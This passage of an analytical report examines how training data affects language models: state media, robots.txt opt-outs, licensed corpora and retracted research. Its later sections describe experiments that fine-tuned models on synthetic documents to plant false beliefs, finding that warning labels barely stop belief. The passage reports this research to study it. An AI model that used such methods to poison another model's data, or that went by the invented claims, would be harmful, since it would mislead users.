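Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* notes that companies had essentially retired the models in the paper by the time the paper appeared. The same team's *Model Audit* therefore repeats the audits on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese. Unlike the original, the rerun leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, which for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 23.8% of them. GPT-5.5 also reproduced the relationship with press freedom across the 37 countries.

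A model's answers can differ little between languages because they are favourable to China in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the more favourable answer in Chinese only 59% of the time, because its English answers already praised China's political system. The *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares models within each language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both. An earlier DeepSeek model, R1, was more favourable than GPT-4o on 99% of questions. Such large differences between companies' models probably come more from post-training, or from Chinese regulators' requirements, than from the crawled web.

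For American models, too, the language gap has other possible causes. Chinese speakers who have no connection with the state may write about China more warmly than English speakers do, and a company may train its model less carefully in languages other than English. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's result has another possible explanation, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. That seems right for China, where they have evidence from the corpus, the memorised phrases and the training experiment, but for the 37 countries in the sixth study they have only a correlation.

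### Added propaganda and missing journalism

Li and colleagues found that independent broadcasters have nearly vanished from new English crawls, while the amount of controlled text has hardly grown since 2013. Waight and colleagues tested the effect of training a model on more controlled text, which is a different change. Neither team measured the effect of training a model on less independent text.

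Losing public broadcasters may affect a model less than adding state-controlled text. A model that loses the BBC's report on a Chinese party congress can still learn from Reuters or a private newspaper, if those are in the corpus. It will also keep the BBC's older reports if the builder uses crawls from before the block. The loss is small, since restoring independent state media to their 2013 level would add about 0.2% to the pages of a 2025 English crawl. However, if a model picks up the balance of what it reads on a subject, halving the independent text tilts that balance as much as doubling the controlled text.

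For these reasons, the withdrawal of public broadcasters probably has little effect on English answers about well-covered subjects. It could matter more for recent events that only a few outlets reported, and for languages such as Māori, where a broadcaster is one of the main sources of text.

Censorship connects the two papers because a government that controls the press both publishes its own account and stops others from publishing theirs. The corpus therefore gains praise and loses criticism, and the audits of commercial models measure the combined effect. Some of the pattern across countries may come from the absence of journalism that was never published, which changes to robots.txt could not restore. Waight and colleagues' training experiment tests only the effect of the added text.

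### State media that a model looks up

A chatbot can also retrieve state media when answering a question, which can affect its answer immediately, regardless of what the model learned in training.

Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine. They asked the questions in the claimants' languages and in English. Four models answered without documents, with Wikipedia articles, or with state-media articles. In one setup the model was given only articles from the country whose language the question was in, and in another it was given articles from all the claimants.

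To measure bias, they compared answers with the country that Wikipedia names as the territory's controller. Let *C* be the rate of agreement with Wikipedia when the question is in the controller's language, and *N* the average rate in the other claimants' languages. The bias is

*(C − N) / N*

If a model agrees with Wikipedia 80% of the time in the controller's language and 40% in the others, the bias is 100%. Bias exceeded 100% for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, when they were questioned in a country's language and retrieved English-language articles from that country's state media. Articles in the country's own language produced less bias. Governments may write more polemically for foreigners, or English may sway models more easily, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

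Showing the models articles from every claimant made their answers more consistent across languages but tended to lower agreement between their English answers and Wikipedia. Overall, state media reduced that agreement in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2. Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8, as expected when the answers are scored against Wikipedia. The models are also old, and Li and colleagues leave tests of newer ones to later work.

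A neutral search may still find more documents from one side than the other. After removing duplicates, Li and colleagues had 215,984 English articles from Russia's state-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukraine's. They extracted factual claims from these articles and grouped them by subject. Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the English claims on most subjects related to Crimea. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. The supply was much more balanced in the Russian and Ukrainian languages.

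Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, examined which outlets AI search systems cite. They used Search Arena, a collection of users' questions and several systems' answers with links to their sources. They kept only questions in a country's national language and citations to that country's own outlets, which left 2,961 citations in 16 countries. The systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets matched for traffic (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 1.87).

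The systems cited state outlets almost exactly as often as the outlets' web traffic would predict, at 1.01 times the expected rate. They cited the matched commercial outlets at only 0.61 times the expected rate, which accounts for the ratio of 1.65 between the two groups. Some of those commercial outlets may have blocked AI crawlers, but Carragher and Carley did not test that explanation.

State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of citations when users asked in the national language and 6.0% when they asked in English. But Russia and China accounted for more than 85% of the citations to state outlets, and the difference between languages was not reliable in a test that gave each country equal weight. Users also asked different questions in each language, whereas Waight and colleagues' audits used translations of the same questions. Carragher and Carley treat the results on AI systems as hypotheses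 for later studies.

A second dataset, built mostly from English questions, showed no preference for state-controlled outlets in any of five systems. It gave weak evidence that public broadcasters are cited less often than their traffic would predict. In the median country of 15, ChatGPT cited them about half as often as predicted, and Copilot about a fifth as often. Blocks on the companies' search crawlers could cause such a shortfall, but with so few countries, ChatGPT's gap could easily be due to chance, and Copilot's is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

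## A model trained with and without the sites that opted out

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared small models trained with and without the text of sites that refuse AI crawlers, and found almost no difference in general knowledge. The filtered models did slightly worse on medical questions and on questions about particular newspaper articles, but chance could explain much of that gap. None of the tests concerned political or moral views.

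### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, and removed documents from sites whose robots.txt files refused AI crawlers as of January 2025. They checked the rules for 11 named crawlers, including CCBot, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, and the rule that addresses all crawlers. The filtered corpus, which they call compliant, had 8% fewer tokens.

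The researchers applied the refusals retroactively, so a newspaper that began refusing in 2024 also lost its articles from 2015. This filter removes more old text than the refusals themselves do, because a refusal doesn't remove pages from earlier crawls.

The largest removed sites mostly covered news, health, or science and technology, but the overall mix of the corpus hardly changed. When Fan and colleagues sorted documents by topic and format, the shares of news articles and science and technology content fell slightly, and the share of personal blogs rose.

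The data compliance gap is the difference in performance between two models that differ only in whether their training data included the refusing sites:

*gap = score with the excluded text − score without it*

A positive gap means leaving the text out made the model do worse on that test. The gap for a given corpus depends on the test, the model's size and design, and the amount of training.

Fan and colleagues measured the gap in two ways. Training both models from scratch measures it exactly for that set-up but takes two full training runs. The second method uses less compute. It trains one model on compliant text, then finishes several copies of it on different data, some with excluded text added back. During this last stage the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, falls towards its final value. The result is an approximation because the copies that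 train on excluded text do so only late and briefly.

### Three models trained from scratch

Fan and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The first used the full corpus and the second used the compliant corpus. For the third, they removed 1,158 news publishers from the compliant corpus to simulate a future in which every news site opts out. This removed about another 4% of its tokens.

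| Score (%) | Full corpus | Compliant | Compliant, news sites removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published average of ten benchmarks | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Average without Winogrande | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |
| Winogrande | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| MMLU | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |

The compliant model has a higher average than the full-corpus model only because of Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to. Without Winogrande, the full-corpus model is slightly ahead. Guessing scores 50% on the test, and there is no obvious reason why removing newspapers and medical sites should help with pronouns. The published average for the third model seems to be a mistake, since its ten scores average about 42.75, the same as the compliant model's.

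Differences this small are probably noise. Fan and colleagues trained one model per corpus, not two as Penedo and colleagues did, so chance differences between runs don't average out. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect on these benchmarks, but it could easily have missed an effect of a point or so.

Some of the benchmarks could hardly have shown a loss. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so guessing scores 20%, and all three models scored within a point of that. MMLU is a little more informative, because the models scored about seven points above chance. But it mostly tests school and professional subjects that thousands of sites explain, so losing newspapers would probably have little effect on the scores.

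Fan and colleagues also tested the models on Pinocchio, a set of factual questions in several categories. The compliant model did noticeably worse on structural questions, whose answers come from tables, lists or databases, and on adversarial questions, which contain claims altered to mislead models. The researchers suggest that the excluded science and medical sites contain many structured documents, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. These are reasonable guesses, but the experiment didn't isolate either cause.

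Removing the news sites as well did not lower scores on Pinocchio's questions about facts that change over time, or on its political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Fan and colleagues conclude that the effect would remain minimal even if all news publishers opted out. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment removed only 1,158 publishers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined 3,668 news outlets, and many smaller sites also carry news.

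### Putting medical text and news back

For the method that needed less compute, Fan and colleagues took compliant models that had trained on 90 billion or 1.6 trillion tokens and finished their training on another 10 billion or 100 billion. They also trained some copies on the excluded text of large news, medical, or maths and science sites.

| Test and total training | Compliant only | News added | Medical text added | Maths and science added |
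|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, 100 billion tokens | 57.4 | 57.2 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| PubMedQA, 1.7 trillion | 61.4 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 61.6 |
| Pinocchio health and science, 100 billion | 41.5 | 41.3 | 42.1 | 41.6 |
| Pinocchio health and science, 1.7 trillion | 44.5 | 44.7 | 46.9 | 45.6 |
| Pinocchio changing facts, 100 billion | 53.0 | 54.2 | 54.3 | 52.8 |
| Pinocchio changing facts, 1.7 trillion | 52.8 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
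| Reuters-QA, 100 billion | 52.9 | 52.5 | 51.7 | 52.7 |
| Reuters-QA, 1.7 trillion | 65.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 65.3 |

Fan and colleagues think medicine is the only subject with a consistent gap, but the evidence is modest. On PubMedQA, a test built from biomedical research papers, adding medical text raised the score from 61.4% to 63.0% in the longer run but slightly lowered it in the shorter one. The benchmark's usual test set has 500 questions, so the gain is eight more correct answers. Pinocchio's health and science questions are better evidence, because adding medical text helped in both runs, and by more than the other additions did.

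Adding news text raised scores on changing facts by 1.2 and 1.3 points in the two runs. These similar gains are weak evidence that news helped, because adding medical text, which has no obvious relevance to changing facts, raised the same score by 1.3 points in the shorter run. Adding news didn't help on questions drawn from Reuters articles in either run.

The medical sites also added far more text than the news sites, about 10 billion tokens compared with about 1 billion. Fan and colleagues mixed each set into 4.5 trillion compliant tokens at its natural rate. At those proportions, the last 100 billion tokens of the longer run would include roughly 220 million tokens of medical text and only 22 million of news. So little news is unlikely to have a measurable effect, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence that news is unimportant.

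### Questions from the *New York Times*

One test came closer to measuring the effect of losing a particular source. Fan and colleagues sampled 12,800 *New York Times* articles from the full corpus and had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write 1,000 four-option factual questions based on them. The full-corpus model answered 28.9% correctly, the compliant model 27.5%, and the model without news sites 27.3%.

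This is the order one would expect if removing the articles had removed some knowledge. However, a score of about 28% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of

*√(0.28 × 0.72 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points,*

which is as large as the difference between the first two models. Results from the cheaper method don't settle the matter. A compliant model that finished on the full corpus scored 26.9%, lower than the model that never saw the excluded text, while one that finished with only the news added back scored 28.0%. In the longer run, the scores were 30.2% without the added news and 30.1% with it. More training on other text apparently did at least as much for these questions as training on the *Times* itself.

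The loss may still be large compared with what the small models had learned. Guessing scores 25%, so after correction for guessing, the full-corpus model scored about 5.2% and the compliant model about 3.3%. If the difference is real, removing the sites reduced what the model learned from these articles by more than a third, but the test can't distinguish a loss of that size from no loss.

Much larger models answered most of the questions correctly without seeing the articles. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.7% and GPT-4o 89.8%. They may have learned the facts in training, from the *Times* or elsewhere. The wording of the options may also reveal many of the answers, and DeepSeek-R1 had written the questions. A better test would use questions that large models can't answer unless they have seen the reporting.

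The compliant model also reproduced slightly less of the newspaper's wording. When both models were given the first 256 tokens of an article, the compliant model's longest exact overlap with the original was on average about 8% shorter than the full-corpus model's.

### Republication

Fan and colleagues think general knowledge survived largely because other sites republish the removed articles or report the same facts. They cite a check of their filtering, in which they searched both corpora for documents that shared a run of 50 consecutive words with a page from one of three refusing sites. For the *Times*, removing every refusing site lowered the share of matching documents by only about a quarter, from 0.354% in the full corpus to 0.267% in the compliant one.

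This is good evidence that *Times* wording survives on other sites, but it doesn't show how many whole articles do. The paper's examples include a blog that republished a report about a quantum computing laboratory and an entertainment site that quoted a passage from an opinion essay. Both count as matches, though only the blog might preserve all the facts in the original article.

Sites that refuse crawlers also copy text from other sites. Medical Xpress, one of the refusing sites, republishes material from universities and news agencies, and its matches fell only from 0.702% to 0.637%. If it republishes a Stanford press release and then refuses crawlers, a corpus loses that copy but keeps Stanford's and any others. For Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, matches fell from 0.539% to 0.348%. Many of the remaining matches were passages that users had quoted from elsewhere,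 including Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

A search for exact wording misses facts that another reporter has rewritten, so it may understate how much knowledge survives.

Experiments that remove particular facts from the training data support the republication explanation. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports on models given further pretraining on Persian text. Removing the text that supported the facts reduced the models' recall of them, but removing a similar amount of other text hardly changed it. Removing a whole newspaper is more like the second case if other sites have reported the same facts.

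*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a finer test using Wikipedia. The researchers retrained a model without an article and compared the probabilities it gave to the correct answer and to plausible wrong ones. They called a fact unique if the retrained model no longer favoured the correct answer, and inferred if it still did, presumably because other articles supplied enough information. In *Rewriting History* (2025), removing documents relevant to a fact also made a model less likely to learn it, but did not always stop the model from doing so.

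Nobody has yet separated the *Times* questions about facts that other sites repeat from those about facts that only the *Times* reported. If republication explains the small gap, the compliant model should match the full-corpus model on the repeated facts and do worse on the others. An average over both kinds of question could hide a serious loss of original reporting.

### How far the small gap generalises

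Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a model with 1.5 billion parameters may be too small to show the full effect. Larger models memorise more from rare text, so they might lose more when a newspaper is removed from the training data. But they might also learn the same fact from a single remaining copy elsewhere, which a small model would not. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

All three models trained from scratch received 100 billion tokens. In the compliant models' training data, other text replaced the removed documents, so the comparison measures the effect of changing the mix of text, not of having less text. A company that has already used nearly all the good text it can find might not have other text to replace those documents.

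*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned on all 2,657 articles in a set with one fine-tuned on only the 1,431 that were permissively licensed. The second model's accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.1). This doesn't show that the excluded articles were better, because the second model also had 46% fewer articles to learn from.

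Using FineWeb-Edu probably reduces the gap too. Its educational filter favours explanatory text and may discard much ordinary news before the opted-out sites are removed. If so, the model trained on the full corpus would also lack that news. Repeating the experiment on FineWeb without that filter would be a fairer test of what newspapers contribute.

The lack of political and moral tests matters more for claims about bias. Pinocchio's PolitiFact questions test whether a model can judge if political claims are true, not whether it favours higher taxes or a particular government. Two models could have the same average score on science questions and still describe a protest differently. The small data compliance gap is therefore not evidence for or against the worry that selective opt-outs make a corpus more partisan.

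### Apertus, trained with opt-outs at full scale

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a larger version of the experiment that includes a matched model for comparison. Developers have trained much larger models on filtered text, though, and the best documented are the Apertus models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They took the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and fetched their robots.txt files in January 2025. If a site's file blocked AI crawlers, they removed the site's text from every crawl from 2013 to 2024. They kept sites whose file they could not find. The filter removed about 8% of English tokens and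 4% of non-English tokens.

| Base model | General language understanding | Factual knowledge | MMLU alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 |

The smaller Apertus model is competitive with Llama, which shows that a developer can respect opt-outs retroactively and still train a useful model. The larger one is well behind on factual knowledge. Neither result isolates the effect of opt-outs, because the models also differ in their other data, their languages and their training methods. The factual average also includes several tests of regional knowledge, which favor Apertus because it was trained on so much multilingual text.

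Another likely cause of the larger model's weakness is a learning rate that was too low, so the model may have learned too little from the text it had. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued training both models under the same retroactive rule, the smaller on about 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on about 2 trillion. They found that the larger model did better with twice its original peak learning rate, and concluded that the original rate was probably too low.

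Xu and colleagues also show that the amount of data lost depends heavily on how one treats sites whose wishes are unknown. For MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images, excluding sites known to refuse removes about 2% of the data. Keeping only images from sites in their database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%. If the law required evidence of permission instead of the absence of a refusal, the loss could be far larger than the one Fan and colleagues tested.

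### Training only on openly licensed text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tried something close to that stricter rule in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They collected 8 terabytes of text that was in the public domain or licensed for anyone to use, change and share. It comes from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, Wikipedia, computer code and some web pages. They kept pages from the open web only if they had a suitable Creative Commons notice, and they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand because a notice may cover just one picture on a page.

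Kandpal and colleagues then trained otherwise identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on their filtered mixture beat the FineWeb model on MMLU and on ARC, a test of school science. It did significantly worse on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA, which test everyday reasoning. They point out that the Common Pile has few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sports, kinds of text that other research has linked to HellaSwag scores.

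In this controlled comparison, leaving out text clearly changed what a model could do. Whether the model got better or worse depended on what was missing, and a single average would have hidden much of the change. Fan and colleagues' filter changed the training mix much less, which helps explain why they found so little effect.

Kandpal and colleagues also trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters. The one trained on 1 trillion tokens beat models trained with similar amounts of compute on more than half of the benchmarks. They had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to train the other on 2 trillion tokens. That model was competitive with Llama 2 7B, but Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, was better on most tests. Openly licensed text was enough to match models from 2023, but there may not be enough of it to match newer ones.

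Developers can partly fill the shortage with generated text. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a corpus that combines permissively licensed text with text generated by permissively licensed models. Models trained on it outperformed those trained on other permissive corpora, and the gap widened as models grew. But the generated text makes it hard to tell how much the original sources contributed.

### Norwegian books and newspapers

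An earlier study, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger benefit from publishers' text. Norway's culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, so the National Library and two universities trained models with and without copyrighted books and newspapers. With rightholders' consent, they could use library deposits and some paywalled articles that a crawler would have missed.

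Their base corpus had 40 billion words, and the extended corpus, which added the publishers' material, had 82 billion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each for the same number of steps, so training covered the base corpus about three times and the extended corpus about twice. Across 28 Norwegian language tasks, the extended model scored 6.73% higher on average, in relative terms rather than percentage points.

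They also gave the base model 10,000 more training steps on different parts of the publishers' collection. Newspapers raised its average score by 6.37% and nonfiction books raised it by 3.22%, but fiction lowered it by 1.40%. Some of the gain from newspapers may come from the extra training itself, which the original base model did not have. But the fiction model had the same number of extra steps and got worse, so the kind of text mattered.

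The advantage nearly disappeared when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mostly on English, instead of training from scratch. They suggest that Mistral's training data was either so large that more text made little difference, or already included similar copyrighted material. Mistral's developers have not disclosed enough about the data to tell which.

The Norwegian result may differ so much from Fan and colleagues' because newspapers were a large part of the Norwegian text available, while an English model has many other sources for the same skills and facts. Even in Norway, removing a small part had little effect. After the results came out, some rightholders objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers. The team removed about 1 billion words from the base corpus and trained replacements, which performed on par with the originals.

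The Norwegian study also tested social bias, which neither Fan and colleagues nor Kandpal and colleagues did, but it combined bias and truthfulness in one ranking. Among models trained from scratch, the one with publishers' text ranked higher. Among those built on Mistral, the one without publishers' text ranks first in the paper's table, but the one with it ranks higher in the paper's written discussion.

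## Retracted research

When a journal retracts a paper, copies on other sites keep its claims in the corpus, usually without mentioning the retraction. Republication is harmful in this case, although it is useful when a newspaper blocks crawlers, because other sites still carry the newspaper's facts. Language models repeat many claims from retracted papers and seldom identify the papers as retracted. It is less clear whether this is because the retraction notices are missing from the training data or because models train on the notices without learning from them.

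### How a journal retracts a paper

A journal retracts a paper when serious errors or misconduct mean that readers should no longer rely on it. Publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, according to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026). Publishers occasionally remove a retracted paper altogether, but they usually leave it on their website with a changed title, a watermark across the PDF and a notice that gives the reason. Some journals publish the notice as a separate document with its own DOI, a permanent identifier. The Retraction Watch database, which anyone can download, lists retracted papers with the date and reasons for each retraction.

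Many retraction notices contain little information. Of the 10,094 retractions by IEEE, a large publisher of engineering research, 9,526 carry the database's label for notices with limited or no information. Authors who withdraw their own preprints can be just as brief. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) used a language model to screen 6,018 comments from authors who had withdrawn papers from the preprint archive arXiv because of critical errors. Only 2,190 clearly identified the error.

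A retraction doesn't show that the paper's claim is false. Journals retract some papers for plagiarism or for publishing the same work twice, and their findings may be sound. In other cases the data are unreliable, and nobody knows what reliable data would have shown. A well-informed reader stops counting the paper as evidence and believes whatever the remaining evidence supports. This makes a model's answer about a retracted claim harder to grade than its answer about an invented fact.

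### Why a crawl collects the claim more often than its withdrawal

A paper has usually been online for a long time before the journal retracts it. Oppenlaender found a median delay of 41 days at IEEE, 558 days at Elsevier and 1,568 days, more than four years, at PLoS. At one crawl a month, Common Crawl has about 18 chances to save a typical retracted Elsevier paper before the retraction notice appears. Any copies it saves stay in the archive.

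By the time a journal retracts a paper, the claim has spread. Suppose the paper has a preprint, a copy in a university repository, ten press reports and 20 later papers that cite its finding. Counting the paper itself, 33 documents state the claim, and the journal can mark only its own version as retracted. Removing duplicates from the corpus may delete that version. Marking the title hardly changes the text of a full-length paper, so FineWeb's software would probably treat the journal's version, the preprint and the repository copy as duplicates. It would then keep an unmarked one two times out of three.

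Wikipedia's editors correct such claims, but slowly. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. These citations stayed up for a median of 3.68 years before an editor removed them or added a visible warning. Editors took longer to correct citations of papers with many academic citations, although more text elsewhere probably repeats those papers' claims.

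Researchers also keep citing retracted papers. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found that 53% of a random sample of 397 retracted papers were cited a year or more after retraction. The median paper had only one such citation, while a few famous ones had hundreds, including one with 637 of the 2,210 total.

Gracia also searched peS2o, the collection of scientific papers within the open training corpus Dolma, and found about 12,200 of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. In health and biology, peS2o contains nearly half of the retracted papers Gracia searched for. For 115 of 145 papers checked (79%), nothing in peS2o mentioned the retraction. An AI model did the checking, and the matching method failed its first test, although a larger sample later put its precision at 97%. A more important limit is that peS2o holds only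 scientific papers. The rest of Dolma may include news reports of the retractions, so the share of papers with no notice anywhere in the corpus is probably below 79%.

Training data can also miss official corrections to laws. The European Union publishes these corrections separately from the original acts. Gracia looked for 2,082 of them in a dataset of EU law used to train legal models and found that it still had the uncorrected wording in 1,989 cases (95.5%).

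### Whether models recognise retracted papers

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models an easy version of the test. He chose 161 retracted articles that had received unusual attention in the press, on social media and on Wikipedia. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave the models, which had no web access, each article's title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted it.

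| Model | Said "retracted" | Said "not retracted" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 (18%) | 132 (82%) |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 (16%) | 136 (84%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 142 (88%) |

When the models did recognise a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it. Gemma correctly identified a paper on superconductivity as retracted but attributed the retraction to fabricated data and results that others could not reproduce. The journal's notice concerned the origin of the materials, how the authors had processed their measurements and the reliability of the resistance data.

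Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 sound articles. Given the full text, they raised only 55 false alarms, but nearly half of their answers (46,968) were missing or in the wrong format, and a model that always answered "not retracted" would have raised none. Still, the models said "retracted" for 12% to 18% of the retracted articles and about 0.1% of the sound ones, so they had learned to tell some of them apart. All three recognised the same 14 retracted articles, when about 0.5 would be expected by chance. They probably learned of these from similar training data.

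The test may understate what the models had learned. They often explained a "no" by noting that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests they were searching the prompt instead of recalling anything. A question that named the article without supplying its text might have produced more correct answers.

Chatbots can also mistake sound papers for retracted ones. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. The list included 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else in the Retraction Watch database. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers, compared with about 4.5% of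 papers by other people called J. Boldt. They seem to have associated Boldt with retraction without learning which of his papers were retracted.

### Answers that rely on retracted work

Most people ask a chatbot about a subject without mentioning a paper. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues took 61 claims from prominent retracted articles, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true (*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, 2025). About two-thirds of the answers were positive (44% said the claim was true, 10% that research supported it and 13% that it was partly true), and only 1% said it was false.

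Some of these claims may be true, so the two-thirds figure is not an error rate, but at least one is false. The model endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, although the species rests on a single forged fossil and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. The model consistently expressed doubt about five of the 61 claims. Three of those were about public health, and concerned ivermectin, face masks or vaccination against COVID-19. The web has a lot of text rebutting such claims, which may explain the doubt, but OpenAI may also have trained the model to be cautious about them.

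In a second test, Thelwall and colleagues asked the same model to judge the quality of 217 articles that journals had retracted or that had drawn serious criticism. They asked 30 times per article, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, found a higher rate of warnings. They gave chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned a retraction in about half of the 93. DeepSeek almost never found the right paper and invented a reference 82 times. Some of the reliance on retracted work came from the study's design, since the correct answer was always a retracted paper, so the main failure is the missing warnings.

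### Training on text marked as false

An experiment on invented claims suggests that adding more retraction notices to a corpus might do little to stop models from ignoring retractions. In May 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues reported that after training on documents that describe a claim and clearly label it false, a model answers as if the claim were true. They call this effect Negation Neglect.

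Researchers invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. For each claim, they generated many varied documents that treated it as true, then began and ended each document with several sentences warning that the story was fabricated. They fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, on the documents for each claim. They measured belief with 50 questions per claim, some of which tested whether the model would keep to the claim under pressure.

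| Training documents | Average belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Claim without warnings | 92.4% |
| Claim with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| Claim with the true version of events added | 39.9% |
| Claim negated within its own sentence (two claims tested) | 0% and 7% |

The warnings barely reduced belief, even when the researchers placed one before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Labelling the documents as fiction, or giving the claim a 3% chance of being true, did not work either. A specific correction, such as the name of the sprinter who really won, helped much more. When the negation was part of the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", the model mostly learned it. The 7% came from a claim about an invented man who was not a dentist. The model denied that he was one when asked openly but still filled in "dentist" when completing sentences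 about him, apparently because his name and the job had appeared together so often in the training text.

The model could understand the warnings, since belief was only 15.3% when Mayne and colleagues put the same documents in its prompt instead of training on them. To find out why training had a different effect, they trained a smaller model on the flagged documents together with 150 questions whose answers denied or ignored the claim. That model learned to predict the documents just as well while rejecting the claim. When they dropped the questions and continued training on the documents, belief quickly rose again. A model can therefore fit the flagged text without accepting the claim, but ordinary training pushes it towards acceptance for reasons that are still unexplained.

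A retracted paper with a warning added to its title closely resembles the documents whose warnings failed in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, because the short warning is followed by thousands of words that present the finding as true. A separate notice may be no better, since it often identifies the paper without restating the claim. Sentences that directly denied the claim worked best, but many journals can't honestly write one because they know only that the evidence is unsound. They could write "this study does not show that green coffee extract reduces obesity", but the experiment did not test whether a model learns that kind of sentence.

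### How far this carries over to pretraining

Fine-tuning on synthetic documents exaggerates a model's exposure to a claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on different numbers of documents supporting the same false claim. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Few retracted papers can have left that much text on the web. The documents also came all together at the end of training, as in Waight and colleagues' experiment with state media.

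Pretraining text is also more varied. Models have trained on many novels but rarely treat the characters as real people, so at least some kinds of label must work in pretraining. But other pages describe these characters as fictional in plain sentences, and models learn that form of denial best. Mayne and colleagues mention an informal test in which half of the documents affirmed a claim and half denied it within the sentence. Belief in the more absurd claims fell to nearly zero. A famous retracted claim may therefore do a model little harm if many writers have rebutted it directly.

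Other features of retracted claims make them easier to learn. Slocum and colleagues found that models accepted plausible falsehoods more readily than absurd ones, and a retracted claim was usually plausible enough to pass peer review. Many are so specialised that nothing else in the corpus contradicts them. Slocum and colleagues also rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and this made little difference to what the models believed. If pretraining works the same way, a model would give a retraction notice little extra weight for coming from the journal.

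Gracia's work on EU law includes a test with a real training dataset, which found no effect from the uncorrected laws in it. A legal model trained on that dataset preferred the erroneous wording to the corrected wording in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model it was built from. Each error probably appeared only a few times in the training data, too few to have a measurable effect. Both models are of an older kind that fills in missing words, so the result is only a rough guide to current chatbots.

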